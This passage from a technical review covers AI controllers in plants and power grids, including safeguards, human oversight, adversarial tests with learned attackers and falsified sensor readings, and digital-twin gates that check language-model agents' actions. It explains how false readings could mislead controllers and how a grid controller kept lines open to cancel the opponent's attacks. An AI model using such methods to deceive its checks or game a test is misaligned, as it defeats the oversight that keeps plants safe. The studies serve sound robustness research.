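They then connected the controller to live readings and asked whether experienced operators were satisfied with its instructions. For six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and typed the ones they accepted into the control system. This was the first stage where the AI's choices moved real liquid, so it could reveal a gap between the model and the plant that replay would miss. If engineers could not explain the controller's behaviour, or if its energy benefit was unclear, they sent it back for more training.

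Human review also made this stage easier than the real task. Recommendations that operators rejected never reached the valves, so nobody saw their effects. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff say the AI can operate both valves at the same time but a person cannot. If so, manual entry could not fully test how the AI would run the column.

Direct control began on 17 January 2022. The partners had required the AI to run the column for at least 30 days before a scheduled shutdown. It ran for 35 days (840 hours) without a manual takeover or any product outside its specification. A single run of that length, in one winter, can only rule out fairly frequent failures.

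Operators could stop the AI and return to ordinary control at any time. During the 35 days, several of them phoned a colleague to ask if they could stop it, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. The calls suggest that some operators did not feel free to stop the AI without permission, at least in a trial whose success depended on leaving it running. Operators who wait for permission may switch back too late, even if the fallback itself works.

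### Limits around the column's controller

Sakura said "the AI model was never the only safety barrier" at Yokkaichi. Rule-based limits constrained the AI's output, and the plant's existing alarms, interlocks and emergency shut-off devices stayed active.

Some of the requirements are public. *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021), a Japanese government document from the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes, covers the project at a stage when operators still made the final decision. It follows guidelines from Japan's Fire and Disaster Management Agency that divide machine learning quality into three levels, two of which appear in the project's entry. "Quality in use" is what the plant needs, for example that the AI never causes conditions beyond the equipment's safe specifications. "External quality" is what the model must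 do to meet that need, in this case keep its output range within those specifications.

The entry also requires stable output under various conditions, defined as prediction accuracy at or above "a certain level", but it gives neither the number nor any test results. The Yokogawa manager who proposed the project and the JSR manager who worked with him had both served on the committee that wrote guidelines for assessing AI in plant safety, so the document is not an outside audit.

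Another case in the same summary, from ENEOS Corporation and the AI company Preferred Networks, requires the system to warn operators with the message "this is an unknown field" when the plant has moved outside the range covered by its training. The Yokkaichi entry has no such requirement. The warning could prompt a handover before the plant reaches any operating limit. It would be less help against an attacker who chose readings similar to the training data.

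### The column after the trial

The AI resumed control after the shutdown and stayed in use through the following year. ENEOS Materials formally adopted it in March 2023. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the AI kept operation stable through outside temperature changes of about 40 °C and cut steam use and carbon dioxide emissions by 40% compared with manual control. The 40% cut is relative to the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, not to the whole plant's steam use.

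Yokogawa also cites the control model's robustness, saying that the same model remained usable after engineers modified the plant during a maintenance shutdown. In a later customer account, it says that a new, more stable version went into service in April 2022, after the shutdown that ended the trial. The two statements may refer to different shutdowns, or the old model may still have been usable when engineers replaced it. Either way, more than one version of the model produced the operating record since 2022.

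By 2026, the controller had been in routine use for more than four years without model-related problems, according to Sakura. The plant's staff say it keeps the liquid level within 5% of the target, and they hope to narrow this to about 2%. All these figures come from Yokogawa, from its customer ENEOS Materials, which owns the plant, or from coverage that Yokogawa wrote or sponsored. ENEOS Materials has its own reason to care whether the column works, but no outside body has published measurements.

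### Google's data centres

Google also began with an advisory system, which from 2016 recommended cooling settings that data-centre staff could accept or reject. The staff learned some useful practices from it, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines, but found that carrying out the recommendations took too much work. Google then let the system control the cooling itself.

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the version that controls cooling directly. Every five minutes, a program in the cloud takes readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and the program selects the combination with the lowest predicted use among those that meet its safety constraints. It sends the selected actions to the data centre, where a local control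 system checks them again before carrying them out.

The system has eight safety mechanisms. Two screen actions in advance: the program discards low-confidence actions, and "two-layer verification" checks the rest against one list of constraints in the cloud and another on site. Continuous monitoring checks for broken constraints, and constant communication links the cloud program to the physical equipment. The other four are for taking control back from the AI: automatic failover to a neutral state, a transfer that avoids sudden changes, conventional rules as a backup, and an operator override.

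Google also narrowed the range in which the AI could look for savings and accepted that it would save less energy. The second check, made by the local system, is valuable because it works even if the first fails. If a fault or an intruder altered the cloud program, the local system could still reject a command outside its own limits, but it would not stop a harmful command within them.

Researchers disagree about what to call this controller. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as confirmed reinforcement learning unless a public primary source shows that it was not predictive control. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, some of them DeepMind and Google staff, describe their reinforcement-learning algorithm in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) as similar to the one in the data centres. The label matters less for safety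 than the design, because the controller relies on a learned prediction to choose its actions in either case.

### Two commercial sites without a simulator

Luo and colleagues tested their controller with Trane Technologies, a building-management company, at a university chiller plant that cooled several campus buildings and at a commercial building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. At both sites, the AI chose setpoints and conventional controllers carried them out, as in Darmstadt.

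The controller had 12 possible actions. At one site, for example, it could set each chiller's water temperature between 40 and 52 °F (about 4 to 11 °C), the flow of cooling water between 700 and 5,400 gallons a minute, and the number of cooling towers between one and three. It could always satisfy the 59 constraints on actions because it could check a setting before sending it. The 24 constraints on readings, such as limits on water temperature, were harder to satisfy because they applied to future measurements. The controller had to predict whether an action would break them.

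The researchers had no accurate simulator of the plant and began with less than a year of records from Trane's rule-based controller. That controller had kept many settings the same throughout, so a neural network could predict energy use quite well from the weather and the building's demand alone. The first models often made predictions without using the control actions, which made them useless for choosing an action despite their low average errors.

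To detect this, the researchers wrote tests based on what engineers already knew. For example, running two chillers takes more energy than running one at a cooling load of 200 tons (one ton is about 3.5 kW), but less at 800 tons. They changed only the number of chillers in the model's input and checked whether its prediction moved in the right direction. They eventually tested a few dozen relationships, and the combined score became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model.

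They also reduced the 176 available measurements to 50 and trained the model only on data from periods of AI control, although the old controller had produced roughly ten times as much data. Fixed rules, rather than the model, chose how many chillers to run, because a chiller could not switch on or off more than once every two hours and the model looked only 15 minutes ahead.

### Choosing an action under uncertainty

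At each step, the program generated up to 100,000 candidate actions that satisfied the action constraints. Ten neural networks with the same design then predicted the effects of each action. Each network started from different random weights and was trained on the data in a different order, so their predictions tended to be similar in familiar situations and to differ in unfamiliar ones. The controller used the differences between predictions as a measure of uncertainty.

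For a reading with an upper limit $u$, let $\mu_c(a)$ be the average prediction for action $a$ and $\sigma_c(a)$ the standard deviation across the networks. The controller kept the action only if

$$\mu_c(a)+\alpha\,\sigma_c(a)\le u$$

with $\alpha=1$. Suppose the limit on the supply water is 45 °F and two actions both have an average prediction of 44.5 °F. If the networks' standard deviation is 0.3 °F for the first action, the total is 44.8 and the action survives. If it is 0.8 °F for the second, the total is 45.3 and the controller discards it.

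It usually chose the surviving action with the lowest value of

$$\mu_E(a)+\alpha\,\sigma_E(a)$$

where $\mu_E$ and $\sigma_E$ are the average and standard deviation of the energy predictions. An action with a prediction of 500 kW and a standard deviation of 10 would beat one with 490 kW and 30. In 5% of steps, the controller instead favoured promising actions about which it was uncertain, in order to learn from them. With a decision every five minutes, that comes to about 14 experiments a day on a working cooling plant. Each experiment first had to pass the same constraint filter.

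The filter worked only if the predictions were good enough, so Trane's control system made its own safety checks and could alter an action before passing it to the equipment. Control went back to the old rules if the AI exceeded a constraint by more than a set tolerance or failed to produce an action. Either company could also switch the AI off. Someone at Trane then had to switch it back on by hand, which prevented the AI from repeatedly regaining control while a fault persisted.

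The constraints sometimes conflicted, leaving the AI with no permitted action. In other cases, the old controller did things that the new constraints prohibited, and the researchers worked with Trane to relax those constraints. Site managers could recognize an unacceptable situation but had never had to express every one as an inequality. A list of constraints can contain mistakes even if the software enforces it perfectly.

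### What the savings figures compare

The commercial tests had the best comparison. The AI and Trane's controller ran on alternate days, and the researchers discarded the first two hours after each change so that one controller's effects would not count towards the other's result. They then compared hours with similar weather and cooling demand. Trane had also tuned its rules beforehand, which made them harder to beat. The AI used about 9% less energy than Trane's controller at the university and 13% less at the commercial building, and it broke the constraints on readings about as often.

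Each test ran for three months in a season between warm and cool weather. The AI saved more in cold weather and at low demand, when the equipment had spare capacity, so a test in the hottest months would probably have shown smaller savings. The researchers could not tell how much each safeguard or design choice contributed, because they did not have time to run the system without it.

Google measured the data-centre result against the centres' performance before AI control. The improvement in cooling efficiency rose from 12% at launch to around 30% nine months later. No conventional controller ran over the same period for comparison, which makes it harder to separate the AI's contribution from other changes. The earlier advisory system saved around 40% of cooling energy, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). The two figures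 may have different baselines, so the difference between them may not show how much the later system's tighter limits reduced savings.

The status of the commercial work had changed little by March 2026. The economics survey still describes it as two live field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout.

### A gas plant in Saudi Arabia

Yokogawa has since applied its method to a larger process. In October 2025, the company announced that several coordinated AI agents were controlling acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant (Control Global, *Aramco and Yokogawa commission autonomous-control, AI agents*). The process uses an amine solvent to strip hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide from natural gas.

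Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone* describes a deployment similar to the one at Yokkaichi. Yokogawa trained the agents in a simulator of the plant, evaluated their reliability and then connected them to a control system with the existing safety functions. The agents took over different parts of the process in three phases. Cook (2025) reports savings of 10 to 15% in amine and steam and about 5% in power. These are early figures from the companies involved, and a detailed evaluation was still under way when they announced the project.

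Yokogawa may also be changing how it builds its simulators. *Refining India 2025* (2025), from the refining trade magazine PTQ, shows a workflow that builds a data-driven simulator from two years of process history and then trains the AI in it. This could save engineers a lot of modelling work, but it could also reproduce the problem that Luo and colleagues found. If a valve hardly moved in those two years, the data contain little evidence of what happens when it moves. Engineers would need to check that the simulator responds correctly to actions as well as matching past readings.

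### Where the assurance came from

Simulation mattered most at Yokkaichi, where engineers trained the controller in a simulator and could reject bad versions before they reached the column. Even there, the ministries' summary lists simulator data only for training, and lists a year of data from the real equipment for testing. The case for letting the AI move the valves then rested on six months of human review, the output limits, the interlocks and the operators' ability to stop it.

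Luo and colleagues did not use simulation to test the controller at the commercial sites, but they discuss it as future work. Constraints, uncertainty estimates and the return to conventional rules provided much of the protection that simulated trials might have. Gamble and Gao's eight mechanisms for the data centres also operate while the plant is running. These safeguards can limit the damage from a bad decision even if nobody predicted its cause, so they are useful when no simulator is good enough.

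### Ordinary faults and hostile inputs

The published tests covered weather, changing demand, variations in raw material and ordinary sensor faults. Luo and colleagues found missing readings, sensors stuck at one value and others that jumped or gave physically impossible numbers. Automatic checks caught many of these, and the program could fill a short gap with an earlier measurement. None of the accounts describes anyone choosing false readings to mislead the AI. Yokogawa's engineers could have searched for such readings in their simulator, as researchers do with the Tennessee Eastman process.

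Some of the safeguards would still help in an attack. The 40 to 52 °F range for a chiller setpoint applies regardless of sensor readings, so false readings cannot make the AI request 60 °F, though they might push it to the wrong end of the permitted range. Limits on measured quantities are weaker, because a false reading can hide the fact that a limit has been exceeded. If a false reading looks normal, the networks' predictions may also agree closely, and the uncertainty estimate would not flag it.

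One of the controller's successes was saving energy at a commercial site by correcting for a miscalibrated sensor. The temperature sensor inside a chiller read 2 °F higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe. The supply water had an upper limit of 45 °F, and the AI learned to set the chiller to 47 °F, which gave a reading of 45 °F on the supply pipe. This correction was right if the chiller's sensor was the faulty one. If the supply sensor was reading 2 °F too low, the water was really at 47 °F, above its limit.

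An attacker who lowered the supply reading by 2 °F could produce the same pattern. The controller retrained every day on the data it collected, so it could learn from a false reading that persisted. As in Darmstadt, the fallback may depend on the same sensor. Yokkaichi's interlocks and emergency shut-off devices might still respond if they have their own sensors, but Yokogawa and ENEOS Materials have not published a test of them against falsified readings.

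## Power-grid agents tested against an opponent

Researchers who build AI agents to run simulated power grids routinely test them against hostile events. Many of these tests use Grid2Op, an open-source simulator from RTE, the operator of France's transmission grid. Grid2Op is the basis of the "Learning to Run a Power Network" competitions, held every year from 2019 to 2023, according to *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026). Another challenge, linked to the European research project AI4REALNET, followed in 2026.

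The test networks have grown. *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022) lists 20 lines and 5 generators for the 2019 competition, and 59 lines and 22 generators for 2020. The 2026 challenge had 186 lines and 62 generators. These networks are simulators rather than digital twins because they are standard research networks with generated patterns of supply and demand and no data link to a real grid.

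### What the agent controls

*Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the last competition of 2020, in which each scenario covered a week in five-minute steps. At every step, the agent received the complete state of the network, including the flow on each line, the power produced and consumed at each point, and how long any disconnected line had been out.

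The agent can relieve a heavily loaded line cheaply by changing the network's topology. Each substation has two busbars, and the agent can attach each line, generator or load to either one. Splitting them between the busbars changes the paths the current can take, and so the flow on each line, without changing any generator's output. The agent can also connect or disconnect whole lines. Redispatch, which raises the output of some generators and lowers that of others within their physical limits, costs more than changing the topology.

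The number of possible topologies makes the problem hard. A substation with six connections has $2^6=64$ arrangements, or 32 if swapping the two busbars doesn't count as a new arrangement. The 2020 network had more than 70,000 discrete actions, plus continuous changes in generation. An agent could simulate an action's effect on the current state before applying it, but the simulation did not reveal future failures. *RL2Grid* (2025) notes that Grid2Op also limits how often an agent can act on the same line and how fast generators can change their output.

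### From one lost line to a blackout

A line that carries too much current overheats, so Grid2Op disconnects it if the overload lasts too long. Its power then moves to other lines and may overload them. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule in the 2026 challenge that disconnects a line on its fourth consecutive step above its limit, or immediately if the flow exceeds twice the limit.

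Suppose a distant power station sends 240 MW to a town over three parallel lines with identical electrical properties. Each line carries 80 MW. Lines 1 and 2 have limits of 150 MW, and line 3 has a limit of 100 MW. Now line 1 fails. A common approximation gives the new flow on another line $\ell$ as

$$f_\ell' = f_\ell + L_{\ell,1}\,f_1$$

where $f_1$ is the flow that line 1 carried and $L_{\ell,1}$ is the share of it that moves to line $\ell$. Lines 2 and 3 each take half, so each now carries $80+0.5\times80=120$ MW. This is safe for line 2 but 20% too much for line 3.

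The agent can reduce the flow from the distant station by 20 MW per step if it raises the output of a more expensive generator in the town by the same amount. It needs two steps to bring line 3 back to its limit.

| Step after line 1 fails | Flow on line 3 if the agent redispatches at once | Flow on line 3 if it waits two steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 MW | 120 MW |
| 2 | 110 MW | 120 MW |
| 3 | 100 MW | 120 MW |
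| 4 | 100 MW | 110 MW, then line 3 disconnects |

If line 3 disconnects, line 2 has to carry all 220 MW. The agent can keep cutting 20 MW per step, but on the fourth overloaded step line 2 still carries 160 MW, so it disconnects too. The same redispatch would have kept the town's power on if it had started ten minutes earlier.

The order also matters during recovery. Once line 1 is available again, the agent should reconnect it before restoring the cheaper power from the distant station. If it restores that power first, the flow on line 3 returns to 110 MW.

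Many grid operators plan for such failures with the N-1 criterion, which requires the grid to keep working normally after losing any single component. The three-line network failed this test from the start, because losing line 1 overloaded line 3. Holding the total flow at 200 MW would have met the criterion, but the town would have paid for the expensive generator all the time.

### How the competition scored agents

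A scenario in the 2020 competition ended early if any consumer lost supply. An agent scored −100 for an immediate blackout, 0 for matching an agent that did nothing, and 80 for completing the week. It could earn up to 20 more points by lowering operating costs, but no agent earned any. The final score was the average over 24 scenarios. Marot and colleagues found the scale too harsh near zero, where failing a few steps earlier could lower an agent's score in a scenario by up to 20 points.

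The 2026 challenge used a different scoring formula, which gave a 20% weight to the use of available renewable energy. Its scores are therefore not comparable with those from 2020.

### The built-in opponent

The robustness track of the 2020 competition added an opponent that disconnected lines. Omnes, Marot and Donnot (2020), in *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems*, describe its design. It attacked once in every 24 hours at a random time, and each attack put one of ten lines out of service for four hours. It chose the line at random with probabilities proportional to

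$$\frac{\rho_i}{\alpha_i}$$

where $\rho_i$ is the present load on line $i$ as a fraction of its limit and $\alpha_i$ is the average of that fraction over time. A line at 90% of its limit that normally runs at 45% was twice as likely to be the target as one that always runs at 90%.

According to Grid2Op's *Opponent Modeling* documentation, a budget limits the opponent's attacks because unlimited attacks would be unfair. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (2021), which describes the next competition, warns that too aggressive an opponent could make the exercise an unrealistic game. That competition kept the average of roughly one attack a day but made the timing less predictable.

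This opponent does not learn from the agent's mistakes. Omnes and colleagues considered a trained attacker but did not build one, because it would have needed reliable and varied agents to train against. Their opponent resembles a series of chance failures on busy lines more than an attack by someone who has studied the controller. Even so, *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey with its own experiments on a small Grid2Op network, found that agents struggled against line attacks.

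### The winners of 2020

The Chinese technology company Baidu won the robustness track with a score of 59.26, compared with Huawei's 46.89. Baidu's team first narrowed the possible actions to 1,000, then trained a neural network to choose among them. An evolutionary search, which varies the network's weights and keeps the versions that perform best, added about ten points in the final weeks.

Huawei's team began with an expert system that searched 200 actions and scored about 40 to 45. A neural network trained to imitate it scored about 40, and reinforcement learning raised this to nearly 50. All the top ten agents on this track simulated actions before choosing one. The fifth-placed team did so without a learned policy and scored 41.38, so some of the winners' success came from the search.

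Nine of the 24 robustness scenarios remained unfinished, most of them in winter, when demand was highest. In one, Baidu's agent survived a severe early-morning attack by taking 20 actions over four hours, in combinations that Marot and colleagues thought would be hard for human operators to study. It then failed after another attack that a person could probably have handled.

Omnes and colleagues also compared agents with and without the opponent:

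| Agent | Had the opponent available for training | Score without attacks | Score with attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu, first place | Yes | 71.21 | 61.05 |
| Huawei, second place | Yes | 63.97 | 52.42 |
| State Grid of China, third place | Yes | 73.73 | 45.00 |
| Earlier Baidu agent | No | 58.21 | 19.10 |
| Reconnects lines only | Not trained | 25.75 | 10.76 |
| Does nothing | Not trained | 0.00 | 0.00 |

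The earlier Baidu agent lost two thirds of its score when the attacks began, which suggests that training with the opponent helped. Omnes and colleagues are cautious about this conclusion because the Baidu agent was the only strong agent in the comparison that had trained without an opponent. The agents also differed in design.

A second test measured how well each agent prepared for a failure. At every step, the researchers simulated the loss of each of the ten attackable lines and checked whether another line became overloaded. They weighted the results so that the two worst cases counted for 95% of the total. Baidu's winning agent did clearly better than the rest. The Huawei and State Grid agents did about as well as the simple rule that only reconnects lines, so their competition scores probably came from correcting overloads after they appeared. Relying on late corrections leaves less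 room for error if a second problem follows quickly.

### An attacker that learns which line to cut

Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, trained the kind of attacker that the competition lacked. It learned by reinforcement learning to cut the lines whose loss most reduced the agent's reward. They tested it on several agents, including one from the Korean university KAIST that had won an earlier 2020 competition without an opponent. They then retrained the KAIST agent against different attackers. The table gives the average number of steps before a blackout, out of a maximum of 864 (three days):

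| Attacks during retraining | Tested without attacks | Tested with random attacks on busy lines | Tested with the learned attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 738 | 44 | 46 |
| Random, favouring busy lines | 776 | 108 | 39 |
| Learned attacker | 864 | 419 | 333 |

Training against random attacks on busy lines, similar to those of the competition's opponent, more than doubled survival under the same kind of attack but gave no benefit against the learned attacker. Training against the learned attacker helped in every test, even the one without attacks, although the grid still blacked out after little more than a day under attack.

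The original agent survived only a short time partly because the attacks were frequent. Pan and colleagues allowed one every 50 steps, or about every four hours, compared with one a day in the competition. They do not report testing the improved agent against a newly trained attacker.

The attacker also worked against agents it had not trained on. After training only against the KAIST agent, it cut the survival of another team's agent from 451 steps to 98. It had apparently learned which lines were important to the network, and those are the same whichever agent is in control.

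In *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control* (2025), agents earned less reward when they trained with an opponent, but their results varied less between runs. The paper presents this as a sign of more robust policies. Consistency between runs is weak evidence of robustness, though, because every run can produce an agent with the same weakness.

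### A controller that avoided the attacks

Krame Kadurha and colleagues found a way to prevent the opponent's attacks in the 2026 challenge. The opponent could attack 22 lines in three regions, but its rules cancelled an attack if any attackable line in the targeted region was already out of service. The team's controller therefore kept one such line disconnected in each region.

In 764 trial runs, the controller faced only 62 attacks and completed 706 scenarios. When the researchers stopped it from opening those lines, it faced 2,378 attacks and completed 679. The second result is better evidence of how well it copes with attacks, because it faced 38 times as many and still completed 89% of the scenarios. Krame Kadurha and colleagues point out that a real attacker could choose a different line and take advantage of the spare capacity the controller had given up.

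Under the same rule, a simpler controller that did nothing completed 152 scenarios, while one that only reconnected lines completed 92, because reconnecting a line could expose its region to a new attack. Judged by these totals alone, restoring lost lines might wrongly seem to be bad practice.

The controller completed 189 of 208 scenarios in the final test without a learned policy. It uses optimisation to propose actions and simulates their effects over the next ten minutes. Krame Kadurha and colleagues tried adding learned components but found no detectable improvement, and a policy that chose actions directly performed worse after training than before. They tested particular models, so their results do not rule out better learned designs.

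### False readings on an intact grid

In all these tests, the opponent attacked the grid itself by taking lines out of service, and the agent received accurate information about the outages. An attack on the agent's observations changes only the readings, as in the Tennessee Eastman experiments with falsified sensors.

An agent can resist one kind of attack and fail under the other. In the three-line network, suppose the agent responds correctly to the loss of line 1, but an attacker lowers the reading for line 3 by 10%. The line carries 120 MW and the agent reads 108, so it begins to redispatch. One step later, the true flow is 110 MW, but the agent reads 99 and stops because the overload seems to be over. The line's protection responds to the true flow and disconnects line 3 two steps later, and the cascade follows. Simulating each action first would not help, since the simulation would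 start from the false reading.

Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, tested a trained Grid2Op agent with false readings on a small network. They averaged the results over 35 episodes of up to 28 simulated days and compared three sources of error:

- **Random faults** set a reading to zero or multiplied it by a random factor, for about half an hour on average. When a new fault had a 20% chance of starting at each step, the agent survived about 95% as long as it did with correct readings.
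- **A gradient attack** could shift every reading by up to 10% at every step. The agent's survival and total reward stayed above 90% of normal, and the attack changed fewer than two decisions per 1,000 steps.
- **A learned attacker** chose when and how to interfere. Survival and reward both fell below 30% of normal, and the attacker changed about 53 decisions per 1,000 steps.

The learned attacker did far more damage, but it also had more freedom. Besides shifting readings by up to 10%, it could replace up to three of them with zero or a very large number, so the experiment does not show how much of the damage came from good timing and how much from the larger errors. A simple plausibility check might catch some of the replaced values. The gradient attack's poor result does not prove that 10% errors are harmless, because that attack aimed only to make the agent's preferred action look less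 attractive at that moment.

Gradient attacks were much more effective against a learned voltage controller in *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, which used a different simulator. The attacker could change voltage readings by up to 0.1, on a scale where 1 is the normal voltage. Over about 1,200 hourly steps, voltage violations rose from 650 to 3,000 under the one-step attack and to 5,437 under the iterated attack. However, the one-step attack reduced the controller's reward more. The study reports that adversarial training kept voltages stable in realistic attack scenarios.

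Ordinary measurement noise is much easier to handle. Hoppe, Bouchkati and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Congestion Management in Low-Voltage Grids*, trained a controller to reduce solar output, car charging and heat-pump use when a local grid exceeded its limits. They simulated operation on the layout of a real German grid and gave the controller readings from only 10% of the connection points. It reduced the total size of the violations by 98.9%, and random measurement noise barely changed this result. Errors in the grid model used for training reduced performance more, even though their standard deviation was only 5% for each line property, but the controller still removed most of the violations.

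### What the simulator leaves out

Grid2Op also has a model gap, because it calculates only the steady flow of power, once every five simulated minutes. That is suitable for studying lines that overheat slowly, but it misses the swings in voltage and frequency during the first seconds after a fault. An agent could choose a topology that looks safe once the flows have settled but that a real grid would never reach, because generators would already have disconnected during the disturbance.

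Protection is also simpler than in a real grid. A counter of overloaded steps replaces protection relays, which detect faults and open breakers, often within a fraction of a second. Real relays can have wrong settings or fail to operate. The competition agents also received complete information at every step, with no late or missing messages unless a tester added them. A delay of one step would matter in the three-line network, where the agent could safely wait only once before redispatching.

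Some omissions make the simulated task harder than the real one. Operators can adjust voltages or disconnect some customers to save the rest of the grid, but the 2020 agents could do neither. Marot and colleagues judged two of the nine unfinished scenarios nearly impossible without such measures.

### Advice for grid operators

In the published plans, these agents advise human operators. Marot and colleagues describe them as assistants, partly because Baidu's agent failed in a situation that a person could probably have managed. Tjhay and colleagues assume that a human dispatcher watches the network and receives a recommendation with its predicted effect and the AI's confidence in it. The dispatcher can accept the recommendation, ask for an explanation or look for another action. Neither group reports a trial in a working control room.

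Human approval protects against false readings only if the dispatcher has another way to see the grid's state. In the tests by Tjhay and colleagues, the attacker changed only the AI's input, so a dispatcher with correct readings could have noticed that a recommendation made no sense. If the same false readings also reach the dispatcher's screen, a bad recommendation may look reasonable.

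## Language-model agents whose actions are tried in a twin first

Several of the grid agents simulated an action before choosing it. A designer can make this step compulsory. The agent proposes an action, a digital twin predicts its effect, and a checker lets the action reach the plant only if the predicted effect is within the plant's limits. The twin stays in use for as long as the agent does, unlike a twin used only to test a controller before it goes into service.

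Much of the interest in such gates comes from work on language models. A language model can read manuals, logs and alarm messages and suggest a response to a fault that no engineer wrote a rule for. It can also give wrong answers that sound confident, so designers look for ways to check its proposals before they reach the equipment.

A twin can sit between an agent and a plant without acting as a gate that blocks bad commands. In *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026), the twin is the interface through which an agent's commands reach a modular production system. The study used 100 test cases to measure how well models chose commands, but did not measure whether a twin would have stopped a bad one.

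### A heater with two thresholds

Vyas and Mercangöz (2024) proposed an early version of the gate in *Autonomous Industrial Control using an Agentic Framework with Large Language Models*. One agent proposes an action, the twin simulates it, and a validator accepts or rejects the result. After a rejection, another agent explains the problem and asks for a new proposal. If the proposals keep failing, a safety system takes over.

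One experiment tested part of this design on a small laboratory heater. For 40 minutes, the agent had to switch the heater off above 27 °C and on below 25 °C. The experiment left out the twin because the task was so simple. Instead, the validator, also a language model, checked each decision against the rule.

| Model | Correct at first | Correct after the check | Decisions made | Time outside 25–27 °C |
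|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 60.0% | 85.3% | 423 | 949 s |
| GPT-4o-mini | 72.5% | 90.0% | 394 | 931 s |
| GPT-4o | 99.6% | 99.8% | 554 | 1,174 s |
| GPT-4 | 93.8% | 96.1% | 128 | 1,337 s |

The check helped the weaker models most. GPT-4 was right far more often than GPT-3.5 but still kept the heater out of range for longer. GPT-4 made a decision only about every 19 seconds, so the previous command stayed in force while the temperature kept changing. Some overshoot was unavoidable because the heater stayed hot after it switched off. An ordinary hysteresis controller would have followed the same rule without mistakes, so the experiment is mainly useful as a test of the correction loop.

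### Two heaters and a paused twin

In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025), the agent had to hold the average temperature of two heaters at a setpoint while a fan cooled one of them. The experiment used both the physical heaters and a twin, which stood in for them and made the runs repeatable.

The models took 34 seconds on average to reach a decision with the physical heaters, compared with 12 seconds in the twin. The real heaters kept running while the agent revised its proposal, so new readings no longer matched the situation it had started from, which led to more corrections and longer delays. The researchers avoided this problem in the twin by pausing it for 30 seconds while the agent planned, which is not possible with a real plant.

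The paper describes the control performance as similar to that of a PID controller, but the average error was larger with GPT-3.5. On the physical heaters it was 1.03 °C, compared with 0.76 °C under PID control. In the twin it was 0.62 °C, compared with 0.21 °C under PID control.

The models were also poor at predicting temperatures on their own. In one example, a model left out heat losses and its 30-second forecast was 3.3 °C too high. This is a good reason to leave prediction to a physics-based simulation. The heater experiment also had a weaker gate than the general design, because after a fixed number of attempts the program applied the best action it had found, even if that action had not passed.

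### Faults in a simulated reactor

In *From Detection to Action*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) tested a much fuller version. Language models choose a recovery plan and the actions to carry it out, using a database of the plant's equipment, operating states and limits. A simulation then runs the actions with the fault included. Ordinary software checks the result against fixed rules, so a persuasive explanation from the agent cannot influence the check. The rules cover broken interlocks, slow recovery, excessive overshoot and commands that would move an actuator too fast.

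One test plant was a simulated stirred-tank reactor with three PID loops. The agent could change the setpoints for temperature, liquid level and inflow. It had an initial attempt and a limited number of corrections, with the limit set at five, before a fixed fallback policy took over. Each fault had ten runs per model:

| Simulated fault | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Fouling that reduces heat transfer | 8 successes | 9 successes |
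| Weakened outlet pump | 10 successes | 10 successes |
| Cooling valve stuck nearly closed | 10 successes | 4 successes |
| Average time per run, all faults | 51.9 s | 43.3 s |

In one fouling run, the cooling valve opened almost fully and the reactor still got hotter. The agent recovered by reducing the inflow, which lowered production and the heat from the reaction. With the stuck valve, GPT-4.1-mini typically needed about two corrections, but GPT-4o-mini never recovered once its first proposal had failed, so a gate that rejects bad proposals does not guarantee that the agent will find a good one.

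The second test plant was a simulated mixing unit with four tanks, where the agent switched pumps and valves on and off. GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in all 50 runs with faults, and GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 41. GPT-4o-mini never left out equipment it needed, but it sometimes switched on a degraded pump that should have stayed off. Vyas and colleagues suggest restricting the agent to the equipment allowed for the chosen plan, which would prevent this error before the simulation starts.

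These success rates measure the agent more than the gate. A reactor run that ended in the fallback counted as a failure, even though the plant might have kept operating safely. The study also assumes that the twin represents the plant well, and both test plants were simulations, so it cannot show how often the gate would approve an action that a real plant could not tolerate. The models were small and inexpensive. Newer models may propose better actions, but that would not remove this uncertainty about the gate.

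Other groups have built similar systems for particular plants. *ADMITBench* (2026) proposes a common format for evaluating the actions these systems suggest and demonstrates it in two profiles. No broader comparison across independently developed plants and vendors exists yet.

### BALLAST, a gate for network changes

*BALLAST* (Mogollon-Gutierrez, Homaei and colleagues, 2026) uses a twin to gate a cyber defence that periodically changes the network addresses of a plant's controllers, so that an intruder's map of the network goes out of date. These changes can also delay legitimate commands or cause them to be lost. If that happens while a valve is moving, the valve may stay in the wrong position until the next control cycle.

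The agent that schedules the changes uses reinforcement learning and is not a language model. It chooses how long to wait, between two and ten minutes, and how to shuffle the addresses. The twin then predicts the effect on two tank levels and the water's pH. If the prediction fails the check, the old addresses stay in place until the next opportunity.

The plant was a simulated version of SWaT, a water-treatment testbed, connected to an emulated network. Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues built the plant simulator from physical equations. For the twin, they trained a neural network on five days of recorded readings. Because the twin was not a copy of the simulator, predicting the simulator's behaviour was a harder test than checking a model against itself.

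For a quantity with lower limit $L$ and upper limit $U$, the gate accepts a change only if the forecasts $\hat{x}_{t+k}$ satisfy

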